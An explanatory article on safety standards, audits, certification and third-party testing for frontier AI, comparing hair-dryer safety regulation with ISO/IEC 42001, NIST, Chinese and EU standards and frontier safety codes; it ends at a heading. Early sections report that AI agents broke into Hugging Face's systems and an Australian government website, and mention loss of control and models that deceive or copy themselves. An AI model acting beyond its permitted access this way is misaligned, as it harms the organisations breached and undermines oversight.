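# Safety standards and third-party testing for advanced AI

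## What are safety standards, third-party tests and certificates?

Safety standards for advanced AI are published documents that state what a developer should do to find and limit the dangers of its most capable systems. In third-party schemes, someone other than the developer tests the model, audits the company or issues a certificate. Boilers, cars and medical devices have gone through such checks for generations, but the practice is recent for AI. Developers still do much of the testing and write their own safety policies, while governments and research groups have built up capacity for outside checks since 2023.

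The subject became urgent in 2026, after AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a wave of similar admissions that followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. Politicians and companies have since promised more testing, auditing and certifying. These are different activities, and going through one does not mean a developer has gone through the others.

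### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the Australian government's wording, "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". That wording doesn't set a cutoff, and laws and codes set different ones.

A model is the trained network. A system is what people use, and it includes the model, its instructions, its safeguards and any tools the developer has connected to it, such as web search or file access. If a developer adds a tool without changing the model, the system may do things that nobody tested. For this reason, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists new tools, extra training for a special field and longer inputs among the changes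 that could call for a new test.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, provides the general vocabulary for checking things against a standard. Conformity assessment is any activity that shows whether a product, process, person or organisation meets stated requirements. Testing means following a set procedure to determine a characteristic of the thing being assessed. AI researchers usually say "evaluation" instead, and mean a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. An audit is an objective judgement, based on evidence, of how far the thing being assessed meets requirements set beforehand. Audits therefore depend on having requirements in place, and many of those for AI are still in draft.

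Certification is a statement by a third party that the object meets the requirements. When a company makes the same statement about its own product, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. Accreditation is a statement by an authoritative body that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Every certificate has a scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Keeping it valid requires repeated checks, called surveillance. Even then, the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

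How much weight an assessment carries depends on who does it. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. The assessment is still first-party if the maker hires a consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a customer does. A third party is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC list regulators and public purchasing agencies as examples of second parties, because these bodies represent users. On that reading, a government institute that tests models to protect the public is closer to a second party than to a third. AI specialists rarely draw this distinction, and the AI Security Institute counts governments among third-party evaluators.

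Outside experts invited by a developer are harder to classify. In November 2026 OpenAI announced "embedded assessors" from four organisations, including Apollo Research. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee approaches Apollo staff without OpenAI's prior approval, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, so the terms of access directly affect whether such work counts as "third-party".

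### A hair dryer, from standard to recall

The heating element of a hair dryer is in effect a bare live wire. A plugged-in dryer that falls into a bath can kill the person who reaches for it. Americans reported 110 such electrocutions from 1980 to 1986.

The remedy began as a voluntary standard. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private safety organisation, revised its standard for grooming appliances, UL 859, so that from October 1987 a dryer had to protect its user if it fell into water while switched off. From January 1991 it also had to do so while switched on. *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011), a rule of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), reports 15.7 deaths a year before the first change, 9.75 a year between the two changes, 1.71 a year in the seven years after the second, and 0.3 a year from 1998 to 2007, when most of the old dryers had probably gone out of use.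 These figures cover only reported deaths and have no comparison group, but the drops fit the timing of the changes to the standard well.

The test laboratory and the certifier, often the same firm, come next in the chain. They test a hair dryer against UL 859, list the supplier in a directory and license a mark for the product. UL and its competitor Intertek both certify against UL's standard, and the CPSC found 16 suppliers in UL's directory and another 42 in Intertek's.

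An accreditor must also check the laboratories. In the United States, for example, OSHA, the workplace safety agency, recognises private laboratories to test and certify workplace equipment under named standards. Recognition covers a laboratory's qualifications for certain products at certain sites. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it does not endorse the equipment.

The market regulator, the CPSC, comes last. It wrote to manufacturers in 2002 that it considered dryers without immersion protection defective, and by 2010 there had been 30 recalls. In 2011 it wrote the relevant sections of UL 859 into a federal rule. The rule makes the missing protection a hazard in law, but does not require anyone to test or certify a dryer. The regulator can therefore order a repair, replacement or refund for dryers without the protection, and border authorities must turn back imports that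 lack it, as CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers* explains.

### The same chain for an AI developer

Standards for managing AI already exist, including ISO/IEC 42001 and a voluntary risk framework issued in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agreed methods for testing the most serious dangers are much less developed. One such danger is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with existing tools such as internet search. NIST announced a first public draft on the subject only on 24 November 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term). OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist for embedded assessments.

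OpenAI said in September that it was working on a standards body with its competitors Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate their own industry.

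Test laboratories are the most developed part of the testing system. NIST's testing centre, CAISSI (then called CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Edwards (2026) adds in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Other testers include Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

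No organization certifies that an AI model is safe. The AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for certification, meaning a confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It made that judgement before February 2025, but nothing in NIST's timetable suggests that test methods have settled since. American states have started with audits of companies instead. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped shape some of the bills, reports that Illinois now requires developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year.

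The accreditor is the newest part of the system and exists mostly on paper. California will keep a register of AI auditors and forbid unregistered firms to offer audits, and a second California law calls for a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors. The Transparency Coalition reports that Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. Customers can use a register to see which firms may do audits. OSHA's kind of recognition also confirms that a firm is competent to test against named standards, so it is possible only where such standards exist.

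The European Union's regulator is the Commission's AI Office. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would create a regulator able to impose "significant penalties", but it has not yet published a draft law, and Piper Alderman note that the thresholds for coverage are still undecided. ITPro reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, that he says show a loss of control.

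### Process standards and performance standards

A process standard states what an organisation must do, such as assessing risks before release, keeping records or putting someone in charge. A performance standard states what the product must achieve and lets the maker choose how. The immersion clause in UL 859 is a performance requirement. A hair dryer must protect against shock in water whether it is switched on or off, and manufacturers can choose among three types of circuit interrupter to provide that protection. The Illinois law is a process requirement because it has developers write, publish and annually update a plan for catastrophic risks.

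A developer can meet every process requirement and still release a dangerous model. A performance limit would address the harm directly. For example, it might require that a system give a novice no meaningful help in making a pathogen. But it is hard to write such a limit so that two competent laboratories would reach the same verdict.

Unlike a hair dryer, which has one use and a well-understood lethal hazard, a general-purpose model has so many uses that its maker cannot foresee all the risks, and the same skill may help a defender or an attacker. Someone must therefore work out which measurable ability leads to which harm. The AI Security Institute calls this risk modelling and found it difficult. Performance varied so much between areas of computer security that a low score in one did not show that a model was weak in the others. Testing directly for the ability to cause mass harm would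 itself be dangerous, so evaluators use substitute tasks and must then show that they are good substitutes.

The measurement also depends on the tester's skill. A model's score can rise with better instructions, extra training or added tools, and drawing out its full ability is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out as much ability as a determined user might. A score below the limit may therefore mean that the model is safe or only that the test was weak.

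Hair dryers also had the advantage of an available remedy. According to CPSC records, the regulator's own research into miniature circuit interrupters made full protection possible, and the strict requirement took effect once engineers knew how to meet it. AI developers have no comparably reliable safeguard to build in. Krywko also observed in 2026, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. The institute's long-term aim was to fix in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold, which would amount to a performance standard. Until evaluators can do this, AI safety standards will rely mostly on process requirements.

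### How a voluntary standard gains force

The CPSC estimated that more than 95 percent of hair dryers on sale complied with UL 859 before the 2011 rule. Compliance was only partly voluntary, since the recalls had begun years earlier. Voluntary standards commonly gain this kind of backing in several ways.

The simplest way to make a standard binding is by contract: a buyer makes compliance a condition of purchase, and a supplier that falls short is in breach. Governments can do the same on a larger scale through public procurement. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) places procurement under the "power of the purse", as opposed to the power to legislate.

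A legislature or regulator can also refer to a standard in law, as the CPSC did in a rule that names a particular edition of UL 859, with revisions up to June 2010. Naming the edition gives certainty, but AI test methods may become outdated within months, so a dated reference could soon tie developers to an obsolete test. Lawmakers can instead use a voluntary document as a starting point for legislation, as the Transparency Coalition says state lawmakers are doing with NIST's framework.

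European product law has its own mechanism, called the presumption of conformity. Legislators set broad requirements, and the European Commission asks the European standards organisations to write the technical details. Once the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal, it counts as a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. Authorities can still rebut the presumption, but the burden is on them. A company that doesn't follow the standard must show in some other way that it meets the law. The standard is therefore formally voluntary, but most firms have a strong reason to use it because it saves effort and reduces legal risk. The EU AI Act relies on this mechanism. Following the EU Code of Practice, the voluntary code for general-purpose models, helps a developer show compliance but does not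 create the same presumption.

Insurers can encourage safety by charging safer companies less. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that inspected and insured boilers, and it grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use this example to argue for accredited AI assessors and suggest lower premiums for developers that undergo credible assessment. They concede that the analogy is imperfect, because a boiler or a car does local damage, whereas one AI failure could lead to claims across the world at once. They therefore want clear liability law to support the insurance.

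In a negligence claim, the claimant must usually show a court that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and a developer that followed it can also use it in its defence. Colorado's AI law included a duty of "reasonable care" to protect against discrimination, but the law was already under revision when Faveri and colleagues described it in 2025.

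A pledge alone carries much less weight. In November 2026 six governments and ten AI companies endorsed the Paris call for AI safety and security, which includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that nobody has explained how the promises will be enforced, and that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed.

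### From Bletchley to December 2026

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The main steps since then are these.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit | Koivula and Tlaie |
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked the order under which NIST was to write AI safety guidelines | Faveri and colleagues |
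| February 2025 | Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute | AI Security Institute |
| July 2025 | The EU Code of Practice specified cases that require independent assessment | Koivula and Tlaie |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI | Edwards |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face | ITPro |
| 15 September 2026 | OpenAI confirmed work on an industry standards body | The Straits Times |
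| September 2026 | OpenAI accepted independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | ITPro |
| By October 2026 | Illinois, California and Virginia enacted measures on third-party AI audits | Transparency Coalition |
| 10 November 2026 | Australia announced mandatory protections for frontier AI | Piper Alderman |
| November 2026 | OpenAI announced its embedded assessors | Boise State Public Radio |
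| November 2026 | Six governments and ten companies backed the Paris call | BetaKit |
| 24 November 2026 | NIST opened its uplift draft for comment, through December and until 22 February 2027 | NIST |

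## What do international and national AI standards require?

General AI standards apply to many kinds of organisation, from a hospital that buys a scheduling tool to a frontier developer. Faveri and colleagues cite a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and argue that having so many leaves firms unsure which ones to follow. Debates about frontier AI usually concern a much smaller group, most of them process standards.

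In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Outside certifiers check companies only against requirements, so a company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to the guidance documents that accompany it.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause by clause

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to direct its work with AI. The requirements begin at clause 4, after the scope and definitions. They follow the same structure as the ISO standards for quality and information security, so a company that already runs one of those systems can extend it.

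Clause 4 requires the organisation to work out its role (developer, provider or user, for example), identify who has a stake in its AI work and write down the boundaries of the management system. Clause 5 puts senior managers in charge and requires them to issue an AI policy that commits the organisation to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement.

Clause 6, on planning, contains the main safety requirements. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks, assesses the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria. Next it chooses controls, which are measures that limit a risk, such as human review or restrictions on who may use the system. Management must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk. In a separate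 impact assessment, the organisation examines how deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies.

The remaining clauses cover keeping the system running. Clause 7 covers resources, competent staff and records; clause 8 covers carrying out the plans; clause 9 covers monitoring, internal audits and management reviews; and clause 10 covers correcting failures to conform.

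ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two developers each find that their model gives a novice modest help with making a toxin. The first holds its model back because its criteria class this risk as unacceptable. The second developer's criteria allow release once a filter blocks the most obvious questions. Both can conform to the standard if they follow their own criteria, keep the required records and obtain management's approval. An auditor could object under clause 6 to a method that ignored harm to the public or could not give consistent results, but could not cite a figure in the standard to show that the second developer tolerates too much risk.

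The organisation must also check its controls against a reference list in Annex A to make sure it has left out no necessary ones. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A controls list* lists 38 controls in nine areas, and Mohandas gives the same totals.

| Area of Annex A | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Give people a way to report concerns |
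| Resources | 5 | Document the data, tools and computing power a system uses |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess effects on society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Define how to verify that a system meets its specification |
| Data | 5 | Record where data came from |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep use within the intended purpose |
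| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities between the parties |

A company doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It records its selection in a statement of applicability and justifies each exclusion. It can base the justification on its own risk assessment, so a weak assessment may lead to a short list of controls.

ISO 42001 certification runs on a three-year cycle. *Understanding ISO 42001* (Manimbo, 2026) describes an audit in several phases in the first year and surveillance reviews in the next two. The auditor looks for evidence that the management system exists and that staff use it. For example, an auditor might pick a control from the statement of applicability, ask the responsible employee how it works and look for records of its use. For testing, the auditor checks that the company defined its measures and pass criteria and then applied them, but does not normally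 repeat the tests. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of the certifiers.

### What a developer's certificate proves

Anthropic (2025) announced in January that it had obtained a certificate for its AI management system. Schellman, an American audit firm accredited for such work by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued the certificate. The certification therefore involved a standard, a certifier and an accreditor, as safety certification for a hair dryer does.

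The certificate is good evidence about Anthropic's management. A competent outsider found that Anthropic had a policy, had assigned responsibilities, had a working process for assessing risks, and had the records and internal audits that the standard requires. Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. Speeki, a company that publishes guidance on the standard, cautions that certification does not mean anyone has approved each AI system.

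An outsider must also find out which part of the company the certificate covers. Manimbo, who leads Schellman's AI and ISO services, writes that organisations can choose the scope of their certification. Anthropic lists the certificate on a help page about commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers users of its consumer products to another page, though this doesn't prove that the certificate excludes consumer products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows a date and a description of the standard, but no scope or audit findings. Anthropic offers the certificate itself through its online Trust Center.

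Certificates at other companies vary widely in scope. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced one for four named services, and Microsoft (2025) announced one for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its business chat tool. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a much wider management system that covers the company's consumer and business products and models.

Even if the certificate's scope named every model, it would leave open the main safety questions about the latest one. A developer can release several models between yearly reviews, and an auditor who samples records may never look at the newest. The certificate doesn't show whether that model can help someone write malicious software, how hard testers tried to draw out its abilities, or whether its safeguards withstand a determined attack. A reader needs evaluation results for the model and its safeguards to answer those questions.

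The Hugging Face breach is weak evidence about OpenAI's management system, because OpenAI does not give the date of its certificate and a single incident could not show how well the system works. Clause 10 requires a company to correct such a failure and act on its causes, so it does not automatically lose its certificate after an incident.

### The case for starting with management

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that many AI failures begin in the organisation. Manimbo lists unclear accountability, insufficient oversight, gaps in data governance and a lack of monitoring as causes. A test result is of little use if nobody has to read it, or if the reader has no authority to delay a release. On this view, a management system is the usual first step, one companies have already taken for quality, information security and privacy. A management system can also work while technical tests are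 still changing, because the duty to assess a new risk doesn't depend on a particular method.

Manimbo adds that certification gives customers something they can verify in place of general claims about responsible AI, and that it serves as evidence of reasonable care. His firm sells these audits, and he offers no figures comparing failures at certified and uncertified companies. His argument is still plausible, but it supports management systems only as a foundation for product tests. He himself writes that the standard does not regulate what an AI system produces.

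### Guidance on risk, impact and testing

Several companion documents give more detail than ISO/IEC 42001, though mostly as advice. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO's general guidance on risk management to AI. It describes a cycle in which an organisation establishes the context, identifies and analyses risks, decides which to treat, and monitors the result. Its annexes list typical sources of risk, such as a high degree of automation or poor training data, and relate risk management to the stages of an AI system's life. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 only in notes, which are not requirements.

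ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on impact assessment. An impact assessment starts from the people affected, whereas a company's risk assessment can easily centre on its own objectives. For a recruitment tool, the assessor would describe the system and its data, identify the applicants and other groups it affects, and record the likely benefits and harms for each. The guidance also covers when to repeat the assessment and who should take part.

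The ISO/IEC 42119 series, which covers testing, comes closest to the concerns of frontier developers. Part 2, a technical specification from 2025, applies established software-testing practice to AI. AI needs extra methods because a fault may lie in the training data or the trained model as well as in the code, and because the correct output is often uncertain. Planned parts cover red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and systems that generate text from prompts. These documents can help two laboratories test in the same way, but they do not set the score at which a frontier model is safe to release.

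### NIST's four functions

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in the US in January 2023, divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers describing the system, its purpose and the people it may affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks found, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them and responding when something goes wrong. NIST breaks the functions into 72 outcomes.

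For example, a bank that plans to use a chatbot for customer advice would record under Map that some customers may rely on wrong answers about debt. It would measure how often such answers occur, then decide whether to add human review, narrow the chatbot's task or drop the project. Under Govern, which applies throughout, the bank would settle who makes that decision.

In its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, as ISO and IEC do. It goes slightly further by advising organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks until they can manage them. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI names 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. NIST does not certify organisations for following the framework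 or the supplement.

### China's numerical pass marks

AI standards can set pass marks for a model's output, as China's do. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. Reviewers were to draw at least 4,000 items at random from the training data, and at least 96 percent had to pass manual inspection. At least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 or more test questions also had to pass. The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

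A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but regulators can still rely on such standards when they assess a service. China's standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438, is mandatory.

These figures come much closer to a performance standard than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, but the tests mostly cover what a model writes. The 31 listed risks include discrimination, infringement of rights and political content that the state forbids. A reviewer can check an answer for these risks far more easily than measure a model's ability to help someone build a weapon. The 2024 document says providers should pay attention to that danger, and to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

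The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024 and revised a year later, is broader and less exact. The first version separates risks inherent in the technology, such as unreliable models or poisoned data, from risks in its use, such as cyberattacks and misuse of weapons knowledge. It matches these risks with technical and organisational measures and gives separate advice to developers, service providers and users. The revised version adds material on grading risks and gives more attention to loss of human control. It is still a policy framework, so a laboratory could not use it alone to pass or fail a model.

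### Benefits as well as harms

Most of these texts also address benefits, though usually in less detail. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative, and requires organisations to plan for opportunities as well as dangers. NIST's framework includes documenting a system's potential benefits. China's limit on needless refusals slightly helps keep systems useful, and its governance framework lists shared benefits among its principles.

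The IEEE 7000 series, from the international engineers' association IEEE, puts more emphasis on human values. IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process for incorporating them into engineering. A team designing a tutoring system, for example, would ask pupils, parents and teachers what matters to them. If pupils' independence ranked high, the team would turn it into a requirement, perhaps that the tutor give hints before answers, and trace it through to the finished design.

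IEEE 7010, from 2020, covers well-being. It recommends choosing indicators in areas such as health, work, education and community, collecting data before and after a system is introduced, and changing the system in response. The tutoring company might find that marks had risen while pupils felt more isolated. Such an assessment can show who gains and who loses, but neither IEEE document obliges a developer to give anyone access to its technology or a share of the revenue.

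### Europe's late standards

The European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act. Their joint committee, JTC 21, is drafting them. The standards are for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or education. They cover how providers manage risks, data and quality, keep logs, inform customers and allow human control. They also cover how accurate, robust and secure the systems must be, and how conformity is checked. General-purpose models have the Code of Practice instead, although a high-risk product may contain such a model.

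The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the furthest along. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it supports Article 17 of the Act and that "quality" here means compliance. A company can choose its own objectives for an ISO/IEC 42001 system, but under EN 18286 the law sets the objective.

Sources disagree on whether EN 18286 is a harmonised standard. CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) marks it as not harmonised, records that a formal approval vote closed in June 2026, and gives a publication date of 4 August. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* describes it as a harmonised standard in force since 14 October. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, publication alone does not create the presumption of conformity, because the Commission must first review the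 text against the Act.

The whole programme is well behind schedule. Slides published by the Council of the EU show that the deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply, and project delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the task, limited resources, the need for consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee, and legal requirements that existing international work did not cover.

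CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 with what they called an exceptional and temporary measure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if its public enquiry ends positively. The committee then deals with the enquiry comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that supporters say the measure balances urgency and transparency, while critics object that a smaller drafting group and shortened steps weaken consensus. Some of the drafters warned of serious harm to standardisation. The critics have a point, since a company could build its compliance work around a first edition that leaves known objections unresolved.

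Lawmakers also gave the committee more time by postponing the high-risk duties. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, who argued that standards and guidelines should be ready before the rules apply. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a Norwegian member of JTC 21 advised companies to keep preparing because the standards will make compliance clearer but not easier. In October 2026 the Commission proposed wider reforms. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four and let companies use interim texts to support conformity.

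Besides speed, the dispute concerns transparency and the range of experts on JTC 21. The European Ombudsman recounts that a complainant preparing a report on the process questioned the Commission about both in January 2025. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for greater transparency in November 2026, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

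### From standards to checkable criteria

When several standards apply to a company, it still has to work out what evidence will satisfy a customer or regulator. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit host of open-source software projects, launched the Appia Foundation in June 2026 to address this problem. Appia's founding members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Siemens and Mastercard. Its executive director, Craig Shank, co-wrote Faveri and colleagues' report on the confusing mass of AI rules.

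Appia plans two layers of public specifications. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer is meant to turn general standards into specific expectations, and the "Assessment Enablement" layer is meant to help assessors check them. For example, a standard may require a company to validate its system, but an assessor would need a criterion that names the property to test, the evidence to keep and the result that counts as a pass. Armilla, an insurance firm and founding member, places the project between standards and assessments.

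The specifications will be divided into modules so that each company can address the ones that apply to its role. Suppose a developer supplies a model to a medical software firm, which sells a note-taking product to hospitals. The developer would show that its model meets the modules for models and pass the evidence to the software firm. The firm would add evidence about its own product, and each hospital would check how its staff use it, so nobody would have to assess the whole chain from the beginning.

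The next company can safely reuse the evidence only if it knows exactly what the assessor tested. If the software firm connects the model to patient records, an earlier test without that connection may no longer apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists details that assessments of frontier models increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities and the checks on the results. With these details, a downstream firm could see what the earlier evidence covers and what it still needs to test itself.

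Appia had not finished its criteria when it launched. Nemko Digital, a founding member that assesses and certifies AI systems, says members write the specifications in working groups open to every member. This brings in people who know the technology, but it also lets developers help write the criteria for their own products and assessors shape a market in which they sell services. Publishing the specifications will let outsiders look for weak requirements. A practical trial would be to give two independent assessors the same system and criteria and see whether they reach the same verdict.

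## What do the codes written for the most capable models require?

Codes for frontier models usually name a few severe dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and commit the developer in advance to a response if a model becomes capable of causing them. General management standards, by contrast, let a company choose which risks to examine and how much risk to accept. Under the frontier codes, the developer still sets most of the limits.

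Such a promise is often called an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model has reached a certain ability, known as a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back. Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, according to *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (OpenAI, 2025).

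### From the Seoul commitments to the EU Code

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned this company practice into a shared promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies initially signed. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, assess severe risks, and set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model it could not keep below its thresholds. The text has no common list of risks or reporting deadlines, and companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

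The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) follows the same outline in much more detail. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, with specific measures under each, and four appendices. According to the Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models the AI Act classes as posing systemic risks, which arise from the most advanced abilities and could spread widely through the European market or society.

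### One cyber risk, step by step

If a developer trains a model that is good at finding flaws in software, a hospital's security team could use it to repair the hospital's systems, and a criminal gang could use it to shut them down.

The developer first identifies the severe risks. Signatories of the Code must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also look for others, such as risks to democratic processes. They write scenarios for each risk. In this case, one scenario might be that a small gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and breaks into many hospitals at once.

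The Code also requires the developer to set thresholds, which it calls "systemic risk tiers". The developer must define them by what a model can do, make them measurable and include at least one that its model has not reached. The Code does not supply any tiers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two for cyber risk. A model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to attacking on a large scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

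The developer then tests the model. The Code requires testers to draw out at least as much capability from the model as the relevant attackers could. For the hospital scenario, testers would therefore give the model hacking tools, allow it many attempts and use a version that does not refuse. Testers also need enough computing power, information and time, and the Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. The developer combines the results with other evidence, such as records of past attacks, to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

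Safety measures limit what people can do with the model. The developer could filter the model's answers, restrict the strongest version to vetted users such as the hospital's security team, or train the model to refuse certain requests. The developer must then test whether attackers can get round these measures.

Developers must protect their models against theft, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Each developer must say which attackers its security is meant to stop, including a group comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and ready-made attack infrastructure. Models less capable than one that anyone can already download are exempt from the security commitment.

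The developer must then compare the estimated risk with the criteria in its framework, adding a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail. It may go ahead with development, use or release only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

OpenAI faced such a decision during training in 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber abilities. OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and paused many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure environments. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model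 improves by trial and error.

If the developer proceeds, it sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It includes the test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The developer must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

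The public may see much less, because signatories have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still calls the summaries a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework and many left safety evaluations out of their model documentation.

Finally, suppose the gang gets past the safeguards and attacks the hospitals. The deadline for a first report starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to trigger the duty to report.

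| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

The developer must update the authorities at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then send a final report within 60 days. It must also look for the root cause, including any safeguard that failed.

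### When outsiders must test, and the exceptions

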